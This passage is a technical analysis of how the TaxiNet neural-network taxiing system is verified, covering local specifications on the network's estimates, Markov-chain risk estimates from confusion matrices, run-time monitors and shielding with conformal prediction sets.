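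Sun and colleagues obtain the second condition by construction. They begin with an arrow between every pair of regions and delete an arrow only when a solver proves that no point in the first region can move into the second. They then work backward from the unsafe regions to find the safe starting states. Their method has to analyse the network itself, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of lasers and obstacle corners. The proof also still depends on modelling assumptions, because it relates the automaton to a linear model of the robot, $x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)} + Bu^{(t)}$, rather than to the robot itself.

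TaxiNet's automaton fails the second condition if "go straight" holds the current heading, as it does in the model. The state `[1][0]` covers every heading up to 11.66 degrees to the right. An aircraft on the centre line that points 10 degrees to the right and goes straight drifts sideways by 17 centimetres per metre. It leaves the centre interval after about 15.5 metres and the taxiway after about 46 metres, but in the automaton it stays in `[1][0]` forever.

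The aircraft can roll off the taxiway with all six constraints satisfied. Suppose the network outputs `[1][0]` throughout. Every estimate is permitted while the aircraft is in `[1][0]`, and `[1][0]` is still permitted after the aircraft drifts into `[2][0]`, because in the model an aircraft in `[2][0]` goes straight along the edge without ever crossing it. This defect is more serious than any gap in the proofs, because the accident requires no delay, gust or unusual start.

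Adding the missing arrows to the three-interval model leaves it with no safe assumption. An aircraft in `[2][0]` may be 7.9 metres from the centre and pointing 10 degrees outward, in which case it reaches the edge after travelling less than 60 centimetres. Others in the same state are even closer, and some leave the taxiway before any turn can take effect. A faithful automaton therefore needs an error arrow for every command in `[2][0]`, and likewise in `[2][2]` and `[0][1]`, so no command is safe in these three states. From the initial state, `[1][0]`, going straight may lead to `[2][0]`, a right turn leads to `[2][2]` and a left turn leads to `[0][1]`, so no command is safe there either.

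Finer intervals would confine the loss to a strip along each edge, and a smaller range of starting positions and headings would also help. The refinements that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested do not confine the loss in this way, because they keep the rule that a turn shifts the aircraft by exactly one interval, however narrow. To fix this, engineers would have to recompute the arrows from the aircraft's speed, its turning behaviour and the duration of a step.

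Every actual position and every estimate should also belong to exactly one interval. The safety property allows a distance of exactly 8 metres, but the published constraint for `[2][2]` excludes actual positions and estimates of exactly 8. The network's outputs always lie in the safe range, and if clipping keeps them there, the network will often output exactly 8. The rightmost interval in the NASA draft includes 8, which is the better choice.

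Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that their method can suffer from *state explosion*, the rapid growth of a model with each added variable. Mitra and colleagues also expect the verification techniques in their survey to have problems with scale. With 101 intervals each for position and heading and ten for speed, there would be 102,010 possible actuals. Grouping the estimates by command would still leave eight states for each actual, so $M_1$ would have about 816,000 states. Model checkers can handle that many, but every further variable, such as a pending command or the wind, would multiply the number again.

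Păsăreanu and colleagues believe that their method extends to *hybrid automata*, which combine a finite set of modes with continuous variables that follow differential equations. This would remove the intervals from the dynamics. The TaxiNet paper does not carry out the extension, though Păsăreanu had already worked with other researchers on generating assumptions for such automata. Tools for hybrid automata usually compute a set somewhat larger than the states the system can reach. An assumption derived from such a set would still be safe, but it could rule out harmless estimates and would no longer be the weakest.

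Păsăreanu and colleagues also leave systems with several learned components, such as a camera network and a laser scanner network, for future work. For these systems, the algorithm would produce one joint assumption, but developers would want a separate one for each component. There may be more than one way to split it. For example, suppose the controller turns left if at least one of the two networks calls for it, and the aircraft is in `[2][2]`, where only a left turn is safe. The joint constraint is that at least one network must call for left. To get separate constraints, the engineers have to require the camera network to call for left and leave the scanner network unconstrained, or the reverse, and the analysis of $M_1$ gives no reason to prefer either.

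## How is a network tested against the constraints, and how well does it do?

Developers can test a network against a local specification with data they already have. They run the network on an image taken at a known position and heading, and check that its estimate is in the set permitted for that position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this a relaxed testing objective. An ordinary accuracy test would require the estimate to equal the actual position and heading. For an image taken in `[2][2]` (right of centre, pointing right), the ordinary test accepts one of the nine estimates, while the test against the specification accepts three. In `[1][0]`, the test against the specification accepts all nine, so the network cannot fail on images taken there.

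One forbidden estimate refutes the claim that the network satisfies the specification, but no number of passes proves it. Suppose a network passes on $n$ independent images from one state. Its true violation rate $p$ in that state could still be as high as the value at which such a clean run has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer would need to test about three million images from that one state without a failure.

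A proof would remove this limit. To prove a property of the form $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$, a network verifier needs both $P$ and $Q$. The specification supplies $Q$, which is the permitted set, but $P$ is still missing because nobody can write down the set of all images that the camera might take in `[2][2]`. Pasareanu ends her slide on the local specifications with the question "DNN verification?" and does not answer it there.

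A verifier could prove a weaker property. In the definition of local robustness, $T(x)$ is the set of answers that must not occur near the image $x$, and it usually contains every wrong answer. If it contained only the forbidden estimates, the property would be easier to prove, because harmless mistakes would be allowed, and it would be closer to what the aircraft needs. It would still cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that they could not use standard checks of this kind on TaxiNet because the network's outputs are continuous, it contains a type of artificial neuron called ELU, and they had no access to the training data.

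### Correct estimates and permitted estimates

An appendix to the 2023 assumption paper lists how often the network reports each position and each heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured these rates on Boeing's 11,108 images.

| True position | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of centre | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| centre | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| right of centre | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

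| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| pointing left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| pointing right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of each estimate is a product of two entries. In `[2][2]`, the network is exactly right with probability $0.602 \times 0.516 = 0.311$. The permitted set also contains `[1][2]` and `[2][0]`, so the probability of a permitted estimate is

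$$0.602 \times 0.516 + 0.398 \times 0.516 + 0.602 \times 0.377 = 0.743.$$

The paper does not print these products, but the same calculation works for all six constrained actuals.

| Actual | Exactly right | Permitted | Most common forbidden estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2][2]` right of centre, pointing right | 31.1% | 74.3% | `[1][0]`, 15.0% |
| `[2][0]` right of centre, straight | 40.6% | 87.9% | `[1][1]`, 12.1% |
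| `[1][2]` centre, pointing right | 49.6% | 89.6% | `[1][1]`, 10.3% |
| `[0][1]` left of centre, pointing left | 30.5% | 97.1% | `[1][0]`, 2.9% |
| `[0][0]` left of centre, straight | 21.5% | 98.6% | `[1][2]`, 1.4% |
| `[1][1]` centre, pointing left | 92.1% | 99.8% | `[2][0]`, 0.2% |

The network is about 31% accurate in both `[2][2]` and its mirror image `[0][1]`, but it does much better against the constraints in `[0][1]`. There, it usually gets the heading right but wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line. This estimate, `[1][1]`, leads to the same right turn as the correct one. In `[2][2]`, the network locates the aircraft better but often misses that it points right, which changes the command. A developer who ranked the states by accuracy would work on `[0][0]` first, although it needs less improvement than all but one of the other states. Using the constraints, they would start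 with the states on the right-hand side of the taxiway.

Even the better figures are poor for a safety requirement. A network does not satisfy the premise of the safety theorem if it violates its specification on a quarter of the images from `[2][2]` or on 0.2% of the images from `[1][1]`.

These numbers assume that the network's errors in position and heading are independent. Without that assumption, the permitted share can only be given as a range. In `[2][2]`, an estimate is forbidden if it has the aircraft pointing left, which happens in 10.7% of cases. It is also forbidden if it has the aircraft centred and straight, which could happen in anything from 0% to 37.7% of cases, depending on whether the network tends to misjudge position and heading on the same images. The permitted share is therefore between 51.6% and 89.3%. For `[0][1]`, it is between 95.7% and 100%, so the two sides still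 differ. Both ranges also depend on the network judging headings equally well at every position, which cannot be checked from the appendix.

The paper compares a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network, but the appendix does not specify which version its figures describe. The appendix's heading probabilities match those in the companion study to three decimals, which suggests that its figures describe the network examined there.

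### Training towards the permitted set

Developers could also use the constraints to train a network. In ordinary training, any estimate other than $a$ counts as an error for an image taken in state $a$. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose accepting any estimate the constraints permit, and expect that this flexibility could lead to a better network, but they did not try it. In the same year, Păsăreanu listed training guided by assumptions and local properties as future work.

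They give no formula, but for a network that outputs a probability $p(e \mid x)$ for each estimate $e$, one is easy to write. The usual loss for an image $x$ taken in state $a$ is $-\log p(a \mid x)$. With $E'(a)$ for the permitted set, the relaxed version is

$$-\log \sum_{e \in E'(a)} p(e \mid x).$$

This penalty is zero when the network assigns all its probability to permitted estimates, however it divides the probability among them. TaxiNet outputs metres and degrees, so its version would penalise the distance from the output to the nearest permitted region.

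A network trained with the relaxed loss alone could satisfy all six constraints using only two of the nine estimates, reporting `[2][2]` whenever the aircraft is to the right or points right, and `[0][1]` whenever it is to the left or points left. If it also reported `[2][2]` on the centre line, the aircraft would turn left into `[0][1]`, recover through `[0][0]` and `[1][2]`, return to `[1][0]` and repeat the cycle. It would weave down the taxiway indefinitely without violating either safety property, but the network would in effect output two steering commands instead of estimating position and heading. Getting usable estimates would require combining the relaxed loss with the ordinary one.

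Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training the network on unlabelled real images, with the assumption over estimates alone as the target, which would avoid labelling the images by hand. The assumption rules out certain estimates after certain others, so it can be used to identify some errors without the actual values. As in testing, the images would have to come from runs in which the network did the steering.

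### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A table of pass rates treats all states alike, but the aircraft visits some of them far more often than others. The companion study handles this by putting the measured error rates back into the control loop. It starts from the *confusion matrix* $C$, in which the entry $C[s, \hat{s}]$ counts the test images from state $s$ for which the network reported $\hat{s}$. Dividing by the row total gives an estimate of the probability of each report:

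$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{C[s, \hat{s}]}{\sum_{\hat{s}'} C[s, \hat{s}']}.$$

For example, the test set contains 7,035 images in which the aircraft points straight. The network classified 4,748 of them as straight, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. The 67.5% in the heading table is the share it classified correctly, $4748/7035$.

The map $\alpha$ replaces the camera and the network. Let $g(\hat{s})$ be the command that the controller issues for the estimate $\hat{s}$, and $f(s, c)$ the state that follows $s$ under the command $c$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

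$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\, f(s, g(\hat{s})) = s'} \alpha(s, \hat{s}).$$

The loop has become a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Standard tools can compute the probability that the chain ever reaches an error state, or does so within a given number of steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that developers routinely compute confusion matrices, so the method fits existing practice. It requires no model of the camera and no access to the inside of the network.

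The three-interval model is small enough to work through by hand. With the appendix probabilities, it gives this chain:

| From | Next state | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `[1][0]` | `[1][0]` 66.0%, `[2][2]` 29.4%, `[0][1]` 4.5% | 0% |
| `[2][2]` | `[2][0]` 74.3% | 25.7% |
| `[2][0]` | `[2][0]` 45.2%, `[1][1]` 42.7% | 12.1% |
| `[1][1]` | `[1][0]` 92.3%, `[0][1]` 7.6% | 0.2% |
| `[0][1]` | `[0][0]` 97.1% | 2.9% |
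| `[0][0]` | `[0][0]` 46.6%, `[1][2]` 51.9% | 1.4% |
| `[1][2]` | `[1][0]` 52.9%, `[2][2]` 36.8% | 10.4% |

An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight, has a 7.7% chance of an error within two steps, 27.4% within five and 49.0% within ten. About 61% of the ten-step risk comes from forbidden estimates in `[2][2]`, and another 34% from `[2][0]`.

The aircraft reaches the dangerous side because of mistakes that the constraints permit. On the centre line, the network classifies 30.4% of the images that show a straight heading as "pointing left". The controller responds with a right turn, and the aircraft arrives in `[2][2]`, where the network performs worst. If the network never erred in `[1][0]`, the aircraft would stay there, and the probability of an error would be zero however badly the network performed elsewhere.

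This counts against the relaxed training objective, which gives no weight to images from `[1][0]`, where better accuracy would reduce the risk most. The local specifications are sufficient for safety if the network always satisfies them. If it sometimes violates them, how often it enters constrained states matters as much as how it behaves there, and the constraints do not cover that frequency.

### Guards and confidence intervals

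The companion study uses a finer grid with five position intervals, on which TaxiNet picked the correct position for 62.39% of the images and the correct heading for 69.99%. The network does best on the centre line, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training data in which the aircraft mostly follows that line. They also report that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left side for the right, but their table shows a few such errors for position and many more for heading. The network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line in eight images, four in each direction, and reported "pointing left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft pointed right.

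The analysis used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, on two Markov chains. The second chain adds a *run-time guard*, a check meant to detect images on which the network will be wrong. The guard consists of rules that an earlier tool extracted from the network. Each rule predicts an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees when the values of neurons in the last three dense layers meet a certain condition. The system discards any image that triggers a rule and takes another one. It aborts after a set number of discarded images in a row, which is ten in the published code.

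Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. On those, accuracy rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading. The share of right-pointing images that the network reported as pointing left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, which removes many of the most dangerous mistakes. But accuracy in the interval just right of the centre fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The guard targets large errors, which are not always the harmful ones. A natural alternative would be rules that predict when an estimate will fall outside the permitted set, since they would not reject images on which the mistake is harmless.

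The computed error probabilities were lower with the guard for both safety properties, and the probability of aborting was very small. The second result depends on the chain's assumption that each new image passes with probability 82.1%, independently of the last one. Under this assumption, ten failures in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, about three in a hundred million. But two images taken a moment apart show the same taxiway in the same light, so if the first fails because it is dark, the second probably will too. The pass rate also varies with the state, from 94.8% for images with a left heading to 78.7% for straight ones, and according to the study, a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

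The probabilities in the chain are estimates from a finite sample. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which takes the counts behind each probability and returns a confidence interval for the probability of an error. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and the guard made the intervals narrower. PRISM evaluated a chain over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but FACT could not analyse more than four steps within two hours.

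The calculation of the published intervals leaves out every transition that never occurred in the data, although such transitions can still happen. None of the 2,101 left-pointing images led to the report "pointing right", but at 95% confidence the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14%. The leftmost position interval has only 398 images, so the corresponding limit for a mistake that never occurred there is 0.75%. The published intervals therefore don't account for errors too rare to appear in the sample, which could matter over a long taxi run.

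### Bright and dark images

The single confusion matrix also does not separate results by lighting. Boeing's dataset mixes bright and dark images, and the companion study assumes a single fixed distribution. In effect, the chain picks the lighting anew at every step, whereas on a real taxiway one dark image is normally followed by another.

Watson and colleagues split the dataset into bright and dark images and built a confusion matrix for each. The parts of the matrices that they print show why heading accuracy drops from 91.25% in bright images to 53.87% in dark ones. The table counts the images in which the aircraft was in the central interval and the network correctly placed it there.

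| True heading | Correct in bright images | Correct in dark images | Reported as pointing left, in dark images |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 964 of 1,038 | 499 of 1,134 | 621 |
| pointing left | 233 of 237 | 473 of 474 | 473 |
| pointing right | 258 of 262 | 84 of 295 | 23 |

In dark images where the aircraft was straight, the network output "pointing left" more often than "straight". The companion study found that TaxiNet does better when the aircraft points left, and suggested camera position as a reason. These counts suggest that another reason may be a bias towards "left" when visibility is poor, which would raise the network's score on images where "left" is correct. The same bias would explain much of the drift to the right in the three-interval chain.

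To combine the two conditions, Watson and colleagues define a *scenario* as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. Let $P_e$ be the transition matrix of the chain under condition $e$, with the error state last. The chain never leaves the error state, so its behaviour over $H$ steps has the form

$$P_e^H = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $b$ holds the probability of an error from each starting state, and $A$ holds the probabilities of ending in each non-error state. If $x$ is a probability distribution over starting states, the probability of an error during the scenario is $x \cdot b$. Two scenarios in a row combine into $(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2)$, where the second term covers an error in the first scenario, or a safe passage through the first followed by an error in the second. The matrices are slow to compute, but this is done only once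 per condition. Computing them all took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet, while a direct PRISM analysis of 64 bright scenarios in a row took 482 seconds.

The table gives the probability of an error over two scenarios (40 steps). The first column of results covers every starting distribution that puts at least 90% of the probability on "centre, straight". The second only requires at least 90% on the three inner position intervals, with any heading. Each entry is the worst case over the allowed starting distributions.

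| Light | Start on the line, straight | Start near the line |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| mixed afresh at each step | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row pools the data as the companion study does. Its 30.7% estimate is ten times the risk in good light and just over half the risk in the dark, so it doesn't match the risk on any likely taxi run.

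Most of the 3.0% comes from the starting conditions. In the conference version of the paper, Watson and colleagues give the error probability for each starting state. Over two bright scenarios, it is 0.9% for an aircraft that certainly starts on the line and straight, and 22.1% for one that starts in the rightmost interval, pointing right. The worst case assigns 90% probability to the ideal start and the remaining 10% to the rightmost one, so the total is $0.9 \times 0.009 + 0.1 \times 0.221 = 0.030$. In a single dark scenario, even the ideal start has an error probability of about 30%.

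Nobody knows in advance how often clouds will cross the sun, so Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any sequence of conditions. They look for a condition $\phi$ on the distribution over states with two properties. If $\phi$ holds at the start of a scenario, the probability of an error during it is at most $\epsilon$. And if no error occurs, $\phi$ holds again at the end. When both are true for every scenario on the list, the reasoning repeats, and the probability of an error over $k$ scenarios in any order is at most

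$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k.$$

A solver checks the two properties for a candidate $\phi$. For bright scenarios alone, the search succeeded with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 9.6% over ten scenarios (200 steps) and 63.4% over a hundred. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, it succeeded with $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 51.8% over two scenarios and 83.9% over five. These last two bounds are correct but too high to be of much use. A better analysis would not lower them by much because, according to the data, the network does fail that often in the dark.

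The same method gave more useful results on a simulated model car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The error probability was 33.8% over four left turns, 6.9% over four right turns, and zero over any number of straight segments. A designer could conclude that this car can be allowed to drive clockwise circuits but needs more work before it drives counterclockwise ones.

Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute numbers "with a grain of salt", because the models are abstract. The TaxiNet figures support this advice. Pooled data gave 30.7% over 40 steps on their grid of five position intervals, while the chain with three intervals gives 49.0% within ten. The results differ partly because Watson and colleagues used joint counts for position and heading, which avoids assuming that the two are independent, and partly because the grids differ. The aircraft can move from the centre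 to the outermost interval in one wrong turn with three intervals, but needs two with five. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable because both use the same grid.

The method also assumes that the light and the grid state together determine the distribution of estimates. Its two light conditions cannot represent dusk, and the paper leaves such continuous changes to future work.

### Testing the model in a new environment

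All of these results hold for the environment where the images were collected, but the confusion matrix may be wrong at another airport. Pasareanu accepts this in her slides and describes the analysis as an average case in which the system should at least be safe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model fits a new environment, but does not apply the method to TaxiNet.

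The model replaces every probability with a confidence interval computed from the counts, and it no longer assumes that each command has one outcome. For every pair of a grid cell and an estimate, the algorithm applies the real controller and equations of motion to the corners of the two boxes and includes every cell that the result may touch. This answers the objection that the TaxiNet automaton leaves out movements of the real aircraft, at least where the motion varies smoothly enough for the corners to be the extreme cases. With a neural controller, the extremes may lie between the corners. In the experiments, the model covered all the observed runs.

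PRISM then searches for the probabilities within the intervals, and the outcomes within the allowed cells, that make the system least likely to be safe. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals.

The second half of the method tests that condition with data from the new environment. For each grid cell, it starts with no preference among the possible error distributions and updates this belief with the new counts. It then draws many distributions from the updated belief. The fraction that lies inside the old intervals is the cell's conformance, and the median over all cells is the conformance of the whole system. The final claim gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe, with this median as the degree of confidence in the model.

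Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. They collected 200 estimates in each of 576 cells. From ten starting positions, the lower bounds on the probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. The real probability is higher, because the agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment. The intervals make the bounds conservative, and how conservative depends heavily on the grid. The bound was 0.036 with cells of width 1 and 0.695 with cells of width 0.75.

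In four new datasets from the original environment, conformance was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant bias added to the estimates, it was 0.0000, and the agent's success rate had dropped to between 50.5% and 2.5%. Conformance separated the two groups perfectly, but these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out every bias between zero and 2.45 units, in a field 12 units wide, because they could not establish whether those environments still belonged to the model. The experiment therefore does not cover small shifts, such as a slightly different camera angle, which a developer would most want to detect.

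The second system is a simulated car that must gather speed to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. The reported lower bound of 0.9991 is for two starting points that are already close to the goal. In one, the car starts 0.25 units from the goal, moving at its top speed of 0.07 units per step.

Using the median is the weak point for safety, because it does not show how low conformance is in the worst half of the cells. Peper and colleagues prefer it to the minimum because some cells have so few images that their conformance is low regardless of how the network actually behaves, and the minimum would then reflect the shortage of data. In the three-interval TaxiNet chain, two of the seven states account for almost 95% of the ten-step risk, and both could fail the test completely without lowering the median to zero. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating the validation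 on the states that carry the most probability in the analysis. For TaxiNet, that would mean collecting images from the right-hand side of the taxiway in the dark.

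## How are the constraints enforced while the system runs?

A local specification lists the acceptable estimates when the aircraft is in `[2][2]`, but nothing on board can confirm that it is there. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore build their run-time monitor from the assumption over estimates alone, which tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning from its known starting state.

### The seven-state monitor

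Before the controller acts on an estimate, the monitor reads it and either moves to a new state or stops the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues print the code for states 0, 1 and 2. The table's other rows follow from the full automaton, which Păsăreanu reproduces in her slides. The last three columns group the estimates by the command they trigger.

| State | Recorded position | "Straight" | "Turn left" | "Turn right" |
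|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `[1][0]` centre, straight | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | `[2][2]` right, pointing right | stop | 2 | stop |
| 2 | `[2][0]` right, straight | 2 | 3 | stop |
| 3 | `[1][1]` centre, pointing left | 4 | stop | 0 |
| 4 | `[0][1]` left, pointing left | stop | stop | 5 |
| 5 | `[0][0]` left, straight | 5 | stop | 6 |
| 6 | `[1][2]` centre, pointing right | 1 | 0 | stop |

Suppose the network wrongly reports `[0][0]` on the centre line. The controller will turn right, so the monitor moves from state 0 to state 1. If the next estimate is `[1][0]`, the controller would go straight on and the aircraft would leave the taxiway, so the monitor stops the system first. If the next estimate is instead `[2][2]`, the monitor moves to state 2. A second `[2][2]` takes it to state 3, and `[1][1]` takes it back to state 0. These state changes match the aircraft's movement from the centre line to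 the right-hand side and back.

The monitor needs only the command that each estimate triggers, because each command has only one outcome in the model. If the record is `[2][0]`, the network can report `[1][0]` a hundred times in a row without changing the record, even though a human observer would start to suspect that the aircraft was on the centre line.

### What a gust does to the record

The table below shows an aircraft that a gust pushes sideways from `[1][0]` to `[2][0]`, a movement the model does not include. The monitor permits every estimate in the table.

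| Event | Aircraft | Monitor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Gust from the left | `[2][0]` | `[1][0]` |
| Correct estimate `[2][0]`, turn left | `[1][1]` | `[0][1]` |
| Correct estimate `[1][1]`, turn right | `[1][0]` | `[0][0]` |
| Correct estimate `[1][0]`, straight | `[1][0]` | `[0][0]` |
| Wrong estimate `[0][0]`, turn right | `[2][2]` | `[1][2]` |
| Wrong estimate `[1][0]`, straight | off the taxiway | `[2][2]` |

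The network and the controller correct for the gust, and the aircraft is back on the centre line by the third row. But the monitor's record is now one interval too far to the left, and no later estimate can correct it. Two ordinary mistakes then take the aircraft off the taxiway, and the monitor allows both. With an accurate record, it would have caught the second.

The wrong record also causes false alarms. While the record is `[0][0]`, the monitor stops the system whenever an estimate triggers a left turn, even though a left turn from the aircraft's real position would be harmless.

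Adding the gust to the model makes the record correct but almost useless. Suppose a gust may put the aircraft in `[2][0]` or `[0][0]` whenever it would otherwise end a step in `[1][0]`. After the first "straight", the aircraft could be in any of the three. A right turn is unsafe in `[2][0]` and a left turn is unsafe in `[0][0]`, so the monitor permits only the three estimates that trigger "straight". Going straight leaves the same three possibilities, so the restriction never ends. An aircraft that a gust has pushed to the right may not turn back, and a perfect network triggers a stop when it reports `[2][0]`, while a network that always outputs `[1][0]` passes.

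If the alphabet includes the actual states, the same gust has no effect and the six local specifications stay the same, provided the recorded position is the one after the gust. The gust causes problems when the aircraft has to be tracked without observing its actual state. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors may sometimes supply the true state.

### How often the monitor intervenes

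Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the monitor with PRISM. They re-encoded the controller and the dynamics, represented the camera and network by error rates from a confusion matrix, and added the monitor with an abort state that the system cannot leave. PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never violates either safety property. This tests the construction and the code, but not the model of the aircraft, because the algorithm derived the monitor from the same dynamics.

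They then computed the probability that the monitor intervenes within a given number of steps, for a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network. In both cases this probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, but much more slowly for the more accurate version.

These results are published only as curves, but they can be calculated by hand from the error rates in the appendix. In the coarse model, every forbidden estimate would cause an error at the next movement. The monitor therefore stops the aircraft at the same step at which an unmonitored aircraft would have had an accident, so the chance of a stop equals the chance of an error without the monitor. The three-interval Markov chain gave a 49.0% chance of an error within ten steps. Continuing the calculation gives about 75% within twenty steps and 88% within thirty.

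The probability of a stop tends to 1 for any network that keeps some fixed chance of a forbidden estimate in the states it visits, not just for TaxiNet. In practice, the rate of stops matters more. For a taxi run of 1,000 steps to end without a stop 99% of the time, the average chance of a stop per step must be below about one in 100,000. With the rates in the appendix, that chance settles at about one in fourteen. Pasareanu concedes in her slides that the monitor is safe but prevents the system from operating.

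### What a safe stop requires

The model treats a stopped system as safe because nothing happens after the stop. A real aircraft needs some distance to stop, however, and according to the monitor's record, every stop begins with the aircraft off-centre or turned. This is because the monitor permits every estimate when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, so it never intervenes there.

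For example, an aircraft that is 2 metres from the right-hand edge and points 20 degrees outward reaches the edge after $2/\sin 20° \approx 5.8$ metres. At 5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs $5^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 6.25$ metres to stop, so it leaves the taxiway even though the monitor rejected the bad estimate in time.

To rule this out, engineers would have to include braking in $M_1$, with speed as part of the state, and treat any departure during braking as an error. The analysis would then have to require braking early enough to prevent a departure. The TaxiNet model includes neither speed nor braking, so the published guarantee assumes that the aircraft can stop instantly.

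In the companion study, where a guard rejects suspicious images, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest gentler responses to repeated failures. The system could slow down or notify an operator, because the cause may be bad weather or a broken sensor. Păsăreanu adds handing control to the pilot as another option. Each of these responses takes time, and something must still steer in the meantime.

In state 1, where only a left turn is safe, the monitor could replace the bad estimate with one that triggers a left turn. The modelled aircraft would continue safely, but the monitor would be steering it by dead reckoning alone. If engineers trusted the record that much, they could leave out the camera and send the command "straight" at every step.

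### Filtering commands instead of estimates

*Shielding* acts one stage later, between the controller and the aircraft. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for controllers that learn by trial and error. A shield is a table that lists the safe commands for each state. If the controller proposes a command that isn't listed, the shield blocks it, and the system can use a listed one instead.

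Păsăreanu and colleagues argue for filtering the estimates because this can prevent errors earlier, and because the same constraints can also be used to test and train the network. For TaxiNet, filtering saves a fraction of one step, since each estimate immediately triggers a single command. It would save more time for a controller that uses one estimate to plan a manoeuvre of several commands, because the monitor could reject the estimate before the manoeuvre began.

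A shield, which filters commands, depends only on the dynamics and the safety property, not on the controller. By contrast, the assumption on estimates contains the controller's logic, so engineers have to recompute it whenever they change the controller, and they cannot compute it at all if the controller is a network that nobody can write as an automaton. A shield can also replace an unsafe command with a safe one, whereas rejecting an estimate leaves the controller with nothing to act on.

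However, a basic shield looks up the true state, which is unavailable to it, as it is to a local specification. On TaxiNet, a shield that looked up the network's estimate instead would never block anything, because the controller's command is always safe for the estimated state. For example, if the aircraft were in `[2][2]` and the estimate were `[1][0]`, "straight" would be on the list for `[1][0]`, so the shield would let the aircraft leave the taxiway. A shield for a system with imperfect perception therefore has to allow for the other states that could have led to the same estimate.

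### Shielding with sets of possible states

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a set of states instead of a single one, and the shield allows a command only if it is safe in every state in the set. In the TaxiNet automaton, the set `{[1][0], [2][2]}` would allow only a left turn, because that is the one safe command in `[2][2]`. The set `{[2][2], [0][1]}` would leave the system *stuck*, with no allowed command, because one state requires a left turn and the other a right turn.

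The sets come from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs a network with a probability for each state and a batch of labelled images that it has not been trained on. In the standard procedure, each of these calibration images gets a score, one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong. The procedure picks a cut-off that only a fraction of about $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. For a new image, the predicted set contains every state whose score would be at or below the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, then

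$$\Pr[\text{the true state is in the predicted set}] \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

This is an average over all states. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set may miss the true state in one image out of twenty, and most of these misses could occur in the few states where they are dangerous.

The shield itself comes from the dynamics. Let $\sigma(s, a)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state after command $a$ in state $s$, if the controller acts as safely as possible for the next $n$ steps and perceives everything correctly. The shield for single states and the shield for a predicted set $C$ are

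$$\Delta(s) = \{a : \sigma(s, a) \leq \lambda\}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Delta(s).$$

Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, a system that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck has a probability of at most $1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'}$ of reaching an unsafe state within $n'$ steps. The bound weakens quickly, reaching 95.8% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps. Earlier shields compared each command with the safest one in the same state. They always left at least one command available, but they could not give such a bound because even the safest command may be dangerous. A fixed threshold makes the bound possible but can leave the system stuck with no permitted command.

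The paper leaves the proof for imperfect perception, the case that motivates the method, to future work. The coverage guarantee holds for images like the calibration images, but the shield changes where the vehicle drives, and therefore which images the camera takes. The paper proposes alternating between collecting images under the current shield and recalibrating, but does not show that this would establish the guarantee.

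The experiment tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The model has 15 states, from five position intervals and three headings. To account for wind and actuator errors, it gives a command to go straight a small probability of turning the robot. Of 5,500 camera images, 825 (15%) were used for calibration. At the strictest setting, $\alpha = 0.005$, the standard procedure would take the fourth-highest of the 825 scores as its cut-off, so a few images would determine the size of every set.

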